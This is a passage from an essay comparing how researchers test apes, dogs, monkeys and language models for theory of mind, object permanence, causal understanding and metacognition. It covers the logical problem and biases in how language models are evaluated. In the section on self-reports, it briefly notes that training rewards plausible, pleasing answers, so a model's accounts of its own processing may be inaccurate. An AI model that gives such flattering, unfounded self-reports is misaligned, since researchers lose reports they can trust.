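Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 about one time in ten, so the first result is weak on its own. When Krupenye and colleagues showed the haystack film to the same apes again, the split was 19 to 12, which is weaker still. The second film's split was 17 to 5, and chance would produce one at least that uneven less than one time in fifty. The case therefore depends on the second film and on the combined results of the 29 apes that saw both.

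To avoid giving the apes a cue, the man kept his eyes on a marker midway between the two places, and twelve people who watched only his approach could not guess which side he would choose. In one version of each film, King Kong changed haystacks while the man was watching, and in the other he changed after the man had left. An ape following a simple rule about hiding places would have looked the wrong way in one of the versions.

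| What the ape expects | Hiding place changes while the man watches | Hiding place changes after he leaves |
|---|---|---|
| He goes to the first hiding place | Wrong | Right |
| He goes to the last hiding place | Right | Wrong |
| He goes where he last saw the target | Right | Right |
| He goes where he believes the target is | Right | Right |

The last two rows are the same. An ape could pass both versions by using the rule that agents look for things where they last saw them. Krupenye and colleagues acknowledge that, in principle, this rule could be used to pass any false-belief test in which an object changes place. In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017) reported that apes also pass a test in which they have to help a person rather than just watch one. That makes it less likely that the result depends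 on eye tracking, but the object in their test changed place too.

### The logical problem

Nobody can see a belief. A chimpanzee that attributes one has to work it out from observable cues, such as where the other animal was facing when the food went behind the barrier. Call the cues c. A mind-reader first infers a mental state, m = f(c), and then predicts an action from it, a = g(m). A behaviour-reader goes straight from the cues to the action with a rule h, and the two make identical predictions whenever

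h(c) = g(f(c))

A mind-reader has to work from observed behaviour, so a subject that only reads behaviour could use the same cues and pass any test that a mind-reader passes. Philosophers call this the logical problem. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli has come to think that, because of it, the usual kinds of experiment can't show that a subject reads minds. He calls his version the Asymmetric Dependency Problem, since mind-reading depends on reading behaviour but not the reverse.

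The problem is a special case of underdetermination that is hard to resolve. With Clever Hans, a screen could hide the cue while leaving the arithmetic question intact. But removing every cue to what another animal has seen would also prevent a mind-reading animal from succeeding, because it needs those cues to infer what the other has seen.

One reply is that the behaviour-reader needs an implausible number of rules. Suppose there are five cues that a rival has seen some food, and five things a rival does about food it has seen. A subject that links each cue to each action needs 5 × 5 = 25 rules, while one that sorts all the cues under "has seen it" needs 5 + 5 = 10, and can predict all five actions from a sixth cue as soon as it learns that cue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Tomasello and Josep Call defended theory of mind in chimpanzees on similar grounds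 in 2006, arguing that it explains many results at once while the alternative needs a separate rule for each. Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers added that critics propose each rule only after the experiment it is meant to explain. Call and Tomasello (2008) make the related point that an animal that recognises another's goal can predict what the other will do in new situations.

Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, had already warned that accumulating results is not enough. She imagines three animals that steal food from a companion. One grooms him and snatches the food when he lies back, another waits until he is sexually excited, and the third throws something and takes the food while he gives chase. An observer may see deceit in all three, though each animal may have learned just one trick. This is a good objection to collecting anecdotes, but it has less force against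 evidence from a single animal that passes many different tests, most of them new to it, because that animal would need many tricks.

A better objection, which also follows from what Heyes says, is that the intermediate representation need not stand for a mental state. A chimpanzee could group all five cues under "has had a clear line to the food" and need just as few rules. So unification is evidence that the animal has a single intermediate representation, but not that it has the concept of seeing. This gap is serious for theory of mind but matters much less for world models. If a chimpanzee keeps an up-to-date record of what another animal has had a clear line to, and uses it to predict what that animal will do, it already has a small model of that animal.

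### The goggles test

Heyes proposed an experiment to close the gap. A chimpanzee first tries on two pairs of goggles, one with red rims and one with blue. It can see through only one pair, and the colours are swapped for half the animals. From a distance, the pairs differ only in colour. Separately, the chimpanzee learns to take advice about hidden food from a trainer who stayed in the room while someone hid it, and not from one who left. In the test trials, both trainers stay while the food is hidden, one in red goggles and one in blue, and afterwards each points to a container.

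The chimpanzee has never seen anyone else in goggles, so it can't have learned how people in red ones behave. The colour is informative only if the animal applies its own experience to someone else. Heyes would also reward both choices equally on these trials, or reward neither, so that the animal couldn't learn the answer during the test.

In *The goggles experiment*, Karg and colleagues (2015) ran a version with chimpanzees, and the results again depended on the task. When the researchers measured whether chimpanzees followed a masked person's gaze, the chimpanzees did not use their own experience of the mask to work out whether the person could see. But when they had to steal food from a human competitor, they preferred to reach from behind a screen they knew was opaque rather than one that looked identical but that they had seen through.

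In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action in a false-belief test* (2019), Kano, Krupenye and colleagues combined the idea with the King Kong films. An experimenter showed each of 47 apes a cloth barrier, which was opaque for some and see-through at close range for the others. Both kinds looked the same from a few metres away. The next day, all the apes watched the same film, in which a man sees King Kong hide an object in one of two boxes. The man then goes behind the barrier, and King Kong moves the object to the other box before taking it away. Apes that had learned the barrier was opaque should expect the man to go to the first box, while those that had learned it was see-through should expect nothing in particular, because the man would have seen King Kong take the object away.

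The researchers scored how long each ape looked at the two boxes:

score = (time on first box − time on other box) / (time on both)

The 13 apes from the opaque group that looked at either box favoured the first one. The 17 from the see-through group showed no clear preference. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. Both groups watched the same film, so a rule about how people behave in such scenes can't explain the difference by itself. Kano and colleagues also checked that the two groups had paid equal attention to the object and the barrier, which addresses the worry that the barrier distracted one group.

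This is clever but not strong evidence. More than a third of the apes looked at neither box, and the groups did not differ in where they looked first, which had been the main measure in 2016. Attempts to repeat the infant studies behind the method have had mixed results, especially with the version of the story used here. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access* reports that dogs failed a related test. Ravens and jays, however, seem to draw on their own experience when they guard hidden food from thieves.

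The logical problem also remains in a weaker form. Kano and colleagues grant that an ape could learn that the barrier blocks a line of sight, as a fact about the barrier, and then apply a rule it already had about agents whose line of sight is blocked. That rule is much more abstract than "he will look where he last saw it", and the ape must apply what it learned about its own view to someone else. But it could do so without attributing an inner experience of seeing to anyone. Kano and colleagues cite a 2018 study with mirrors, which let a person see a chimpanzee without a direct line of gaze to it, as evidence that chimpanzees distinguish seeing from having a direct line of gaze.

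Even an ape that understands seeing may not understand belief. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill have suggested that people have a fast, simple system that registers only where an agent last encountered an object. An ape with such a system could pass every test described so far, but it would fail when the false belief is about what an object is rather than where it is, for example when someone wrongly thinks that two views of one object are views of two. Kano and colleagues recommend testing apes on this kind of false belief next.

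### Sally and Anne in print

Language models scored much higher on written versions of the same tests, but researchers agreed much less about what the scores meant. In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's newest models solved most of the false-belief stories he gave them. Within weeks, another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, showed that small changes to the stories could make a model fail. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside it. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would believe it held chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model gave the same answer, even though Sam could now see the popcorn.

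Ullman's change is a control condition because a system should change its answer if it tracks what Sam can see, but not if it has merely learned how such stories usually end. Kosinski's 2024 published version included similar controls. Each of its 40 tasks had eight versions, including some in which the character's belief was true, and a model had to get all eight right to solve the task. GPT-4 solved 75 percent of the tasks, about as many as would be expected of six-year-olds, while earlier models from 2022 and 2023 solved at most 20 percent.

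Natalie Shapira and colleagues, who named their paper after Clever Hans, tested a range of models on several sets of social-reasoning problems and found some ability but little robustness. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat them on false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but did badly at recognising a faux pas, apparently because it tended not to give a definite answer about what the speaker knew. All these models are now obsolete, but a correct answer about Sally and her basket is still nearly worthless as evidence on its own, because the story must be among the most familiar in psychology.

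### Playing against an opponent

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), Sohail, Zhong and colleagues avoided the familiar stories by having models play a game against computer opponents. Mentalization means using theory of mind, here to guide one's own choices.

Their first game has an employee, who works or shirks, and an employer, who inspects or doesn't. In each of 150 rounds, both choose without knowing what the other will do. The subject always played the employee. The employer was a program that tracked how often the employee worked and allowed for the effect of its own choices on the employee. The researchers gave some models an ordinary prompt and told others to predict the employer's choice before making their own. GPT-5 got only the ordinary prompt because it already reasons before it answers.

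| Player | Average payoff (0 to 1) | Payoff when told to predict first | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 people | 0.55 | | |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | | |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.56 | Better than chance |
| DeepSeek | 0.36 | 0.50 | About chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.28 | 0.45 | Worse than chance |

With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek worked in about 1 percent of rounds and GPT-4.1 in about 5 percent, so they barely responded to the employer. Telling them to predict helped a lot.

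To find out how the players chose, Sohail and colleagues fitted several mathematical models to each group's choices. The simplest learns which option pays and ignores the opponent. The next, called fictitious play, estimates how likely the employer is to inspect. After each round it corrects the estimate p by a fraction η of the error:

new p = p + η(x − p)

Here x is 1 if the employer inspected and 0 if not. Influence play, the most sophisticated, also accounts for how the employer will react to the player's own choices. It fitted people and GPT-5 best, as well as GPT-4.1 and Gemini once they had to predict. When DeepSeek had to predict, its best fit moved up from learning about payoffs to fictitious play.

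The researchers describe these as signatures of mentalizing, but the Gemini result is a reason for caution. Gemini's choices fitted the model with the richest view of the opponent, yet its stated predictions were less accurate than a coin toss. Across the groups, players who switched more often between working and shirking earned more, so having to make a prediction may have helped partly by making models switch more. A prompt that only told them to vary their choices would have been a useful control. Even the best-fitting model can fit badly. GPT-5 switched in 53 percent of rounds, while simulations of influence play with its fitted settings switched in 43 percent.

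The second game was rock-paper-scissors with the moves renamed J, Q and Z. The simplest of the three opponents did not reason about the player, and each of the others reasoned one step further than the one before, so a player had to think one step ahead of its opponent. GPT-5 did better than people against all three. Its performance improved as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people's fell slightly and DeepSeek's fell sharply. A further analysis suggested that GPT-5 usually picked the right depth of reasoning for each opponent, while people did so reliably only against the simplest.

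GPT-5's prompt listed the last ten rounds and it had no time limit, whereas people had a three-second limit and had to rely on memory. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same record would make the comparison fairer. They also found no reliable link between choosing the right depth and scoring well, in either people or models.

The games show that GPT-5 could use an opponent's behaviour to guide its own over many rounds, which stories about Sally don't test, but they don't solve the logical problem. Fictitious play keeps a running estimate of how often the opponent makes each choice and corrects it by its errors, much as the Rescorla–Wagner model of associative learning does. Influence play adds a rule about how the opponent's behaviour responds to one's own. Psychologists call these estimates first-order and second-order beliefs about the other player, but a good behaviour-reader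 could have both without any idea that the opponent has a mind. The opponent in this experiment was a short program and didn't have one.

### A goggles test for a reader

The goggles test works because the ape has never seen anyone behind that barrier and can draw only on its own experience. A language model has read many accounts of people who couldn't see through a wall, a blindfold or an envelope, and of what they did as a result, and a text-only model has no visual experience of its own to draw on.

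Something similar is still possible if "seeing" means receiving information. Suppose a model can request documents through two channels, red and blue. The red channel delivers them intact and the blue one delivers blank pages, and in half the conversations the colours are reversed. Nothing in the prompt describes the difference. The model then reads that Sally learned where the marble was from one note, and that Anne sent her a second note through the blue channel, saying she had moved it. The model has to predict where Sally will look. It can work this out only from its own experience of the channel, and the answer can't have been in its training data.

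A model that passed would have applied what it had learned about its own access to information to someone else, which is worth knowing. But it could have passed by reasoning that the blue channel loses messages and that people who miss a message act on old news. This is the line-of-sight objection again, and it is stronger for language models. We can doubt that apes have such a general rule, but we can be sure that a language model has met it in text, which often states the beliefs that an ape cannot observe ("she still thought it was in the basket"). The channel test would therefore rule out memorised stories but not general rules learned from reading.

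The mind-reader and the many-rules behaviour-reader differ in whether there is a middle step, m, between cues and predictions. Researchers can look for that step inside a network and change it, which no behavioural test can do. If all the model's answers about Sally depend on one internal record of where she thinks the marble is, changing that record should change its predictions of where she will look, what she will tell Anne and whether the empty basket will surprise her. If the model has a separate rule for each question, changing one answer should leave the others unchanged. Researchers can therefore test the unification argument experimentally in a network, while in apes it is an argument about elegance.

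Sohail and colleagues could not look inside the commercial models they tested, but they cite correlational work on open models that found activity related to another person's perspective, and more of it in larger models. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Nikhil Prakash and colleagues tested whether such activity affects a model's answers. They gave an open-weight Llama model stories in which two characters each change something, sometimes without the other seeing, and swapped the model's internal activity between stories. The model linked each character to an object and its state, and looked up that link when a question required it. When the story said that one character could see the other, the model formed a separate marker for this and used it to update its record of what the first character believed. So in these short stories the model does seem to use an intermediate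 record of who saw what.

Behavioural tests can help researchers decide whether to call that record a belief. People form beliefs from what they are told and what they infer, as well as from what they see. If the record changes in the same way when Sally gets a phone call from Anne, or notices marble-sized scratches on the lid of the box, it is closer to a belief than a list of things she has looked at would be. Researchers need tests like these even when they have internal evidence, to find out what the record stands for.

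### "Functional theory of mind"

Rane and colleagues meant their label "functional theory of mind" for models that pass such tests when researchers lack evidence that a causal model produces the answers or have not run enough adversarial controls.

The label is useful because it lets people report a result without first settling the logical problem. It should apply to apes too, because the apes that watched the King Kong films also met a behavioural standard, and nobody has found the representation underlying their glances. Using the qualified term for machines and the plain one for animals would assume from the start that the two differ.

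A claim that a model has "functional theory of mind" also has to name the test. GPT-3.5 met the standard for Sam's labelled bag but not for the transparent one, so an unqualified claim would have credited it with too much. The term also has another meaning. Matthew Riemer and colleagues (2025) use it for the ability to adapt to another agent, as opposed to merely predicting what that agent will do. GPT-5 showed a good deal of this ability at rock-paper-scissors, but a model could pass every Sally–Anne test and have none of it. To many philosophers, "functional" suggests something stronger still, since functionalists hold that a state that plays the causal role of a belief is a belief.

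I would keep the label only as a temporary one.

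## Failed tests that do not show a missing ability

Chimpanzees seemed to know nothing about what others can see until researchers had them compete for food instead of beg for it. Research on a simpler question, whether dogs can keep track of something that has gone out of sight, has followed a similar course.

### Dogs and the moving container

Object permanence is the understanding that things still exist when they are hidden. Piaget tested it in children in two ways. In a visible displacement, the child watches an experimenter put a toy into one of several boxes, and most children can find it by about 12 months. In an invisible displacement, the experimenter puts the toy in a small container, moves the container behind a screen, secretly leaves the toy there and then shows the child the empty container. The child has to infer that the toy is behind the screen, which most children can do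 by about age two.

Dogs are good at visible displacements, but the findings on invisible ones have changed more than once. In the early 1990s researchers reported that dogs passed. Later experiments suggested that the dogs had followed cues from where the container or the experimenter ended up. Fiset and Plourde (2013), in *Object permanence in domestic dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) and gray wolves*, found that adult dogs and wolves passed the visible task but failed the invisible one.

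Dogs' failure at invisible displacement tasks that use a container is weak evidence that they can't work out where a hidden object has gone. Voudouris and colleagues argue that the dogs may only have been following the container. In 2014 Corsin Müller and colleagues showed that carrying the reward in a container also makes dogs worse at visible displacement tasks, where there is nothing to infer. The container itself therefore makes the task harder, though dogs might still fail the invisible task without it.

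Researchers at the University of Kentucky tried a different way of moving the food out of sight. They put it in one of two boxes at the ends of a long beam, then either turned the beam or led the dog around it. Both boxes had treats under a false bottom so they smelled alike.

| What moved | Correct choices (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| The beam, by a half turn | 34% |
| The beam, by a quarter turn | 82% |
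| The beam, by a quarter turn behind a barrier | 53% |
| The dog, a quarter of the way round | 82% |
| The dog, halfway round | 81% |

After a half turn, the beam looks the same as before, but the boxes have swapped places. A dog that remembers where the food went in will go to the wrong box, which would explain why the dogs scored below chance rather than at chance. After a quarter turn, neither box is where a box used to be, and the dogs did well. When a barrier hid the turn, their scores fell to about chance, so smell and cues from the experimenter can't explain their success.

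The Kentucky team acknowledged that a simpler explanation remains. The dogs might have learned to associate one box with food and kept watching it, without representing the food inside.

Other tests don't require the dog to search. *Now You See It, Now You Don't* (Zentall and Pattison, 2016) reviews experiments in which dogs looked longer at events that should be impossible. In one, a screen seemed to pass through an object behind it. In another, an object went behind a screen and appeared to come out a different colour or size. The review also reports that dogs could remember an invisibly displaced object for some time.

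Live demonstrations can give dogs unintended cues, so Völter, Tomašić and colleagues (2023), in *Dogs' expectations about occlusion events*, used animated videos and an eye tracker. In one video, a ball rolled behind two walls with a gap between them but did not appear in the gap. The dogs looked at the gap when the ball should have been there, their pupils widened when it failed to appear, and they looked longer at the ball once it came out at the far end. The team then staged the same event with a real ball for 63 other dogs and let them play with it for three minutes. Dogs that had seen the impossible version spent an average of 44 seconds with the ball, compared with 16 seconds for the others. The difference was significant as a share of the three minutes, but fell just short of significance as a share of the time dogs spent with all the available toys.

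These results are good evidence that dogs expect a hidden ball to keep moving. They don't show that dogs can infer an unseen transfer from one hiding place to another, which Völter and colleagues describe as still controversial. The best recent evidence that dogs can do so comes from *People permanence*, which used people instead of objects. Seventy-five pet dogs watched a person hide behind one of two screens, and the experimenters then moved that screen next to the empty one. When the dogs then saw that the person had left the original screen, they could find their owner behind the other one, but only some could find a stranger. Controls ruled out smell, sound and any movement that the dogs might have linked with a reward. Perhaps dogs represent their owners more richly than strangers, or perhaps they just try harder to find them. If the difference is effort, a dog that fails to find a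 toy may not care enough about the toy.

### The trap-tube

The trap-tube tests causal understanding. Food lies in a clear horizontal tube with a hole in the middle of its floor and a trap underneath. If the animal pushes the food with a stick from the end farther from the food, the food comes out at the other end, but if it pushes from the nearer end, the food falls into the trap. In two early studies, only three of nine chimpanzees did better than chance.

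A chimpanzee could succeed without understanding the trap by always pushing from the far end. To test one of the successful animals, Megan, researchers turned the tube upside down so that the trap was on top and could catch nothing. Megan still pushed from the far end on 39 of 40 trials. The researchers concluded that she did not understand how the trap worked, because an animal that did would have had no reason to avoid it.

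In 2005 psychologists at the University of Redlands gave similar problems to adult humans. Like Megan, people tended to push from the far end even when either end would work. The psychologists also showed people drawings of a table with two rakes, each of which could pull in a reward. One side had a hole, but not in the reward's path. Of 19 people, 15 chose the rake on the side without the hole and two chose the other. In a second drawing, with the hole elsewhere, the split was 16 to one. These adults surely understood what a hole does to an object that passes over it.

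They had sensible reasons for their choices. Pushing from the far end moves the food the shorter distance. Avoiding a hole is also reasonable for anyone who is not completely sure that it is harmless. If q is the chance that the hole will catch the food, avoiding it is worthwhile whenever

q × value of the food > cost of avoiding the hole

Pushing from the far end of the inverted tube has no net disadvantage, so even a tiny q is enough to favor it. An animal that understands traps and an animal that follows a rule are both likely to keep doing it, so the inverted tube fails as a control condition for an animal like Megan.

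A better control moves the trap away from the middle, so that the experimenter can place the food where pushing from the far end drives it into the trap. The one capuchin monkey that had reliably solved the ordinary task succeeded on only 20 percent of these trials because it kept pushing from the far end, which is good evidence that it had been following the far-end rule. Two chimpanzees did far better, one making a single mistake and the other three. They may have understood the trap, or they may have followed the far-end rule at first and learned a new one after an error or two.

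Having to use a stick can also cause an animal to fail. *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem* (2009) compared versions of the task with and without a tool and found that including one "profoundly affects" whether chimpanzees succeed. The way they solved the task suggested that they had learned something about how its parts work, instead of treating them as arbitrary cues. In another experiment, apes could either push the food away or rake it towards themselves, and nearly all preferred to rake. Two orangutans and one chimpanzee consistently avoided the trap when it worked but not when it was inverted, yet they failed when they had to push. The pushing task alone would have suggested that these three apes did not understand the trap.

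### An idealised human

Researchers who use the inverted tube assume that a person would ignore a harmless trap, which they could have checked by giving a person the tube. This mistake is an example of what Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation, a term that combines anthropocentrism with confabulation about our own abilities. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, he defines it as tying the criteria for an ability to an exaggerated sense of how well people typically perform.

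Buckner distinguishes anthropofabulation from some more familiar forms of anthropocentrism. Researchers can choose tasks that suit people and ignore what the animal is good at. They can also value an animal's abilities only when they resemble ours. Or they can take a vague term, such as "theory of mind", and define it at the human level, so that anything less doesn't count. Anthropofabulation goes further than this last form because it sets a standard that people themselves seldom meet.

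Buckner's main example is the dispute over whether chimpanzees understand what others see. Sceptics such as Povinelli hold that this understanding requires an ability to reason abstractly about mental states across very different situations. Yet Povinelli has conceded that people don't rely on this ability in most of their everyday dealings. People judged on their everyday behaviour would therefore often fail to meet the sceptics' standard.

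Buckner also points out that an unreliable representation can be adequate for an animal's needs. A subordinate chimpanzee that misses a sign of anger in a dominant one may be killed, while fleeing unnecessarily does it very little harm. It should therefore flee at the slightest sign and accept many false alarms, which are the same sort of error as avoiding a harmless trap. An experimenter who counted the false alarms might conclude that the chimpanzee can't recognise anger, when it only has a low threshold for fleeing.

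Buckner's remedy, taken from David Hume, is to explain the same behaviour in the same way in people and animals. If pushing from the far end of an inverted tube shows that Megan doesn't understand traps, it shows that the adults in California don't understand them either. Young children are another useful comparison. Horner and Whiten (2007) found that children of three and four had difficulty with the trap-tube and tended to copy a demonstrator's actions whether or not they mattered, while children of five and six mastered the task.

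In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner similarly complains that critics of neural networks examine a network's score very carefully but give much less thought to how they chose and scored the human performance they compare it with. The ConceptARC study avoided this problem by judging people's stated rules as well as the models'.

### When the test is the obstacle for a language model

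Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers readily use the distinction between competence and performance to doubt that a language model's good score shows an ability, but seldom to doubt that a bad score shows the lack of one. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the bias of assuming that a failure always shows a missing ability.

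Their main example is a 2024 study by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank of whether models are sensitive to grammar. One way to find out is to ask. The prompt gives two sentences, "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and tells the model to answer 1 or 2 according to which is better English. The other way is to have the model process each sentence and compare the probabilities it assigns to them. The log probability of a sentence is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

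log P(sentence) = Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

If a model gives "has" a probability of 0.03 and "have" a probability of 0.001 after "Every child", and the other tokens are equally probable in both sentences, it rates the grammatical sentence as 30 times more probable than the ungrammatical one. The same model might still answer at random when asked which sentence is grammatical, because it must also compare two quoted sentences and answer with a number. Hu and Frank found that comparing probabilities often gave better results than asking the model directly. They concluded that the question imposes an auxiliary demand, and that such demands "mask the capabilities of smaller language models".

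Comparing probabilities is similar to measuring how long a dog looks at a ball instead of making the dog search for it. Both methods remove a task demand, but they can also make a test too easy. A model could assign a higher probability to "every child has" than to "every child have" because "child has" is more common than "child have". To rule this out, researchers need sentences in which the noun nearest the verb agrees with the wrong verb form.

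Arithmetic is another case in which the format may hide an ability. Voudouris and colleagues give the sum 100100100 + 999999, which is awkward for a model that receives common groups of digits as single symbols. To see why the grouping matters, suppose the software splits numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left:

765|432|1 + 876|543|2 = 164|197|53

No group in the answer is the sum of the groups above it. If the software starts from the right, the groups line up:

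7|654|321 + 8|765|432 = 16|419|753

Now 321 + 432 gives the last group, 654 + 765 gives the middle group and a 1 to carry, and 7 + 8 + 1 gives the first. A model that can add three-digit numbers and carry could easily do this sum in the second format and still fail in the first. This could be why models improved at large sums in a 2024 study by Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse, which Voudouris and colleagues cite.

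Such results show that a model can do more than its score suggested, but its wrong answers can still cause harm. Someone who relies on a model to add up invoices needs to know how often it is wrong in the format they use, even if it could do better in another.

### Too little time, or too many mechanisms

A model can also fail because it has too little computation available. A transformer that has to answer immediately makes only one pass through its layers, and some problems need more steps. Letting it write out its reasoning gives it more passes. Extra computation is also possible without written reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf describe a model called Huginn that can repeat its computation internally.

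In one problem given to Huginn, someone making lamps from glow sticks and jars has to get larger jars because something was too big, and Huginn has to identify what. After a few repetitions, it gives "jars" the higher probability. After more, it switches to the correct answer, "glow sticks". The prompt and parameters stay the same, so the early error came from too few repetitions and does not show that Huginn lacks the ability to solve the problem.

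Competing mechanisms can also hide an ability. In 2022 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied small transformers that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. The networks first memorised the sums in their training data and then developed a general method. They still did badly on new sums for a time because the memorised answers interfered with the method, and their scores improved once training had removed those answers. Someone who looked only at the networks' answers would have thought they developed the method later than they did. The dogs may likewise have had some memory of where the food was that the sight of the container overrode.

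Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard "under ideal conditions", but this definition is useful only if researchers specify the conditions. A model that solves a problem with ten thousand words of reasoning, or with a program it writes and runs, has an ability that it lacks when it has to answer at once. In the dispute over letter strings, GPT-4 needed code to work out positions in a shuffled alphabet. Millière and Rathkopf add that people also have to track positions, but can do so with little trouble by looking back at the printed alphabet. That could explain why the same demand hurt GPT-4 more than people.

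### A different method can still be a good one

The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe, mechanistic chauvinism, affects how people interpret success. It is the assumption that a model lacks a real ability if it gets its answers in a different way from people, however well it does. Their example is a model that learns a general method of addition unlike the one people use. Whether a model can add depends on how far its method generalises, so this model can add if its method works for any pair of numbers, whereas a model with only a look-up table of sums can't.

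This standard is reasonable, and it doesn't excuse every unusual method. Claude solved a ConceptARC puzzle by sorting the digits that stood for colours, but that rule would fail if someone renumbered the colours. The same objection would apply to a person who used the rule.

Millière and Rathkopf want researchers to use human abilities as a guide to what to look for in language models, and to revise the categories as they learn more about how models work. One might object that a model trained on human writing should be judged by human standards, since people are the only undisputed example of a mind that uses language. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities, but they warn against building facts about brains into the definition of an ability, because if memory required neurons by definition, no experiment could show that a language model has it.

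### The same practice for both

Comparisons between people and models are often unfair because people get more help. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested sentences with clauses nested inside one another, such as "The teacher that the students who the coach praises admire is tired." The verb "is" has to agree with "teacher", but two other nouns and two other verbs separate them. People did better than language models on the hardest sentences.

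Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. He added a few examples to the prompt to orient the models too. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen.

The examples might have taught the models something about nested sentences as well as what the task was. But the training and feedback might have done the same for the people, so this is no reason to help only one group. Examples with simpler sentences could show a model what to do without showing it how to handle the difficult ones.

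Making conditions equal is harder when the subjects have different bodies, or none. Animal-AI is a simulated three-dimensional arena where researchers recreate tasks from animal laboratories so that children and computer programs can try the same ones. In 2024 Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues tested language models that accept images by having them steer an agent through the arena. The tasks included judging distances, keeping track of food that had gone out of sight and using tools. The models completed some tasks without special training, but children did better.

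A model may track the food's location correctly and still steer badly, because it has to turn pictures into movements. Comparing each hidden-food task with one that requires the same route to visible food would help separate these problems. A model that fails both tasks may well have trouble steering, while one that reaches only the visible food is more likely to have lost track of the hidden food. The models in the 2024 study are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform in the arena.

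### What an excuse has to predict

If any failure can be blamed on the test, it may seem that no failure can count against a subject. Von Osten reasoned this way when he blamed Clever Hans's mistakes on stubbornness. That excuse gave him no way to predict when Hans would fail.

A good excuse predicts which changed test the subject will pass. The Kentucky researchers thought that dogs failed after a half turn because the scene looked unchanged, so they predicted success when the dog moved and the beam stayed still. They could have been wrong. The explanation from tokens makes an even more specific prediction. If grouping digits from the left causes the errors, they should be most common when the answer has more digits than the numbers being added, as in the sum above. When all the numbers have seven digits, the groups line up from the left as well:

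123|456|7 + 234|567|8 = 358|024|5

A model that did equally badly on both kinds of sum would need a different excuse.

The changed test must also still require the ability. Researchers can easily give a subject so much help that it doesn't, for instance by giving a model examples that contain the answer. The Kentucky experiment used a barrier to check for this. With the barrier in place, the dogs still had the easier quarter turn but lacked the information they needed to follow the food, and they no longer succeeded. If a model still passed after researchers removed the information needed to solve a problem, it would be getting its answers from somewhere else.

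A model may fail a test for some reason other than a missing ability, but any such reason is only a hypothesis until someone changes the test to check it. The reasons proposed for GPT-4o's chance-level score on chains of rewarded choices are still hypotheses.

Repeated failures do count in the end. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a model has an ability and that it lacks it. Each new excuse leads to a changed test, which a model with the ability would pass 70 percent of the time and a model without it 20 percent of the time. One pass raises the probability of the ability from 0.5 to about 0.78. Each failure multiplies the odds by 0.3 / 0.8, or 0.375, so three failures in a row reduce the probability to

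0.375³ / (1 + 0.375³) ≈ 0.05

This assumes that each test removes a different obstacle. Three tests that all keep the same distracting container amount to little more than one.

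## Where a language model differs from an animal subject

A chimpanzee can't tell researchers what it knows about traps, so they have to infer it from its behavior. A language model can write several pages about traps on request, but that text is poor evidence about the process that produced it.

### What a model reports about itself

If a researcher asks a model how it found its way through a maze described in a prompt, it may answer that it pictured the floor plan. But the model learned from text in which people often describe their own thinking this way, so it could give that answer whether or not it had an internal representation of the floor plan. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adds that training rewards plausible and pleasing answers, which makes self-reports even less trustworthy.

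A model's expressions of doubt have the same problem. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin point out in *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) that a model can write "I may be wrong" and still be poorly calibrated. When a well-calibrated model states 80 percent confidence, it is correct about 80 percent of the time, and researchers can check this only by scoring its answers.

A model may also represent something it doesn't report. Othello-GPT has an internal board but can output only moves. Chatbots can say much more, but *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) describes research suggesting that only part of a model's internal activity can influence what it reports. So if a model doesn't mention a map, that is weak evidence that it has none.

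Language is more useful for giving a model instructions than for getting reports from it, because clear instructions make it less likely that a failure comes from misunderstanding the task.

### Monkeys that could decline a test

Animal researchers had to find ways to study metacognition without words. Metacognition is the ability to monitor and control one's own mental states, and one way to test it is to let the animal opt out of a trial.

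In 2001 the psychologist Robert Hampton showed two rhesus monkeys a picture and, after a delay, tested whether they could pick it out from several others. A correct choice earned a peanut and a wrong one earned nothing. On most trials the monkey could decline the test and take a less attractive food pellet instead, but on the rest it had to take the test.

Suppose a monkey remembers the picture on 60 percent of trials and guesses among four pictures on the rest. On compulsory tests it will be right 70 percent of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25). If it declines tests at random, it will also score 70 percent on the ones it takes, but if it declines whenever it has forgotten, it will be right on all of them. Both of Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen to take than on compulsory ones.

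A monkey might also decline the test because the pictures look hard to tell apart, or because it notices itself hesitating between them. Hampton ruled out both explanations by making the monkeys decide before the test pictures appeared. In some trials he showed no picture at the start, so the monkeys had nothing to remember, and they declined these tests much more often.

The remaining gap resembles the logical problem in research on other minds. A monkey could take the safe option when a memory is faint, as it would when a sound is faint, without representing the fact that it has forgotten. Even so, the cue would have to come from inside the monkey, which most controls cannot establish.

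### The Delegate Game

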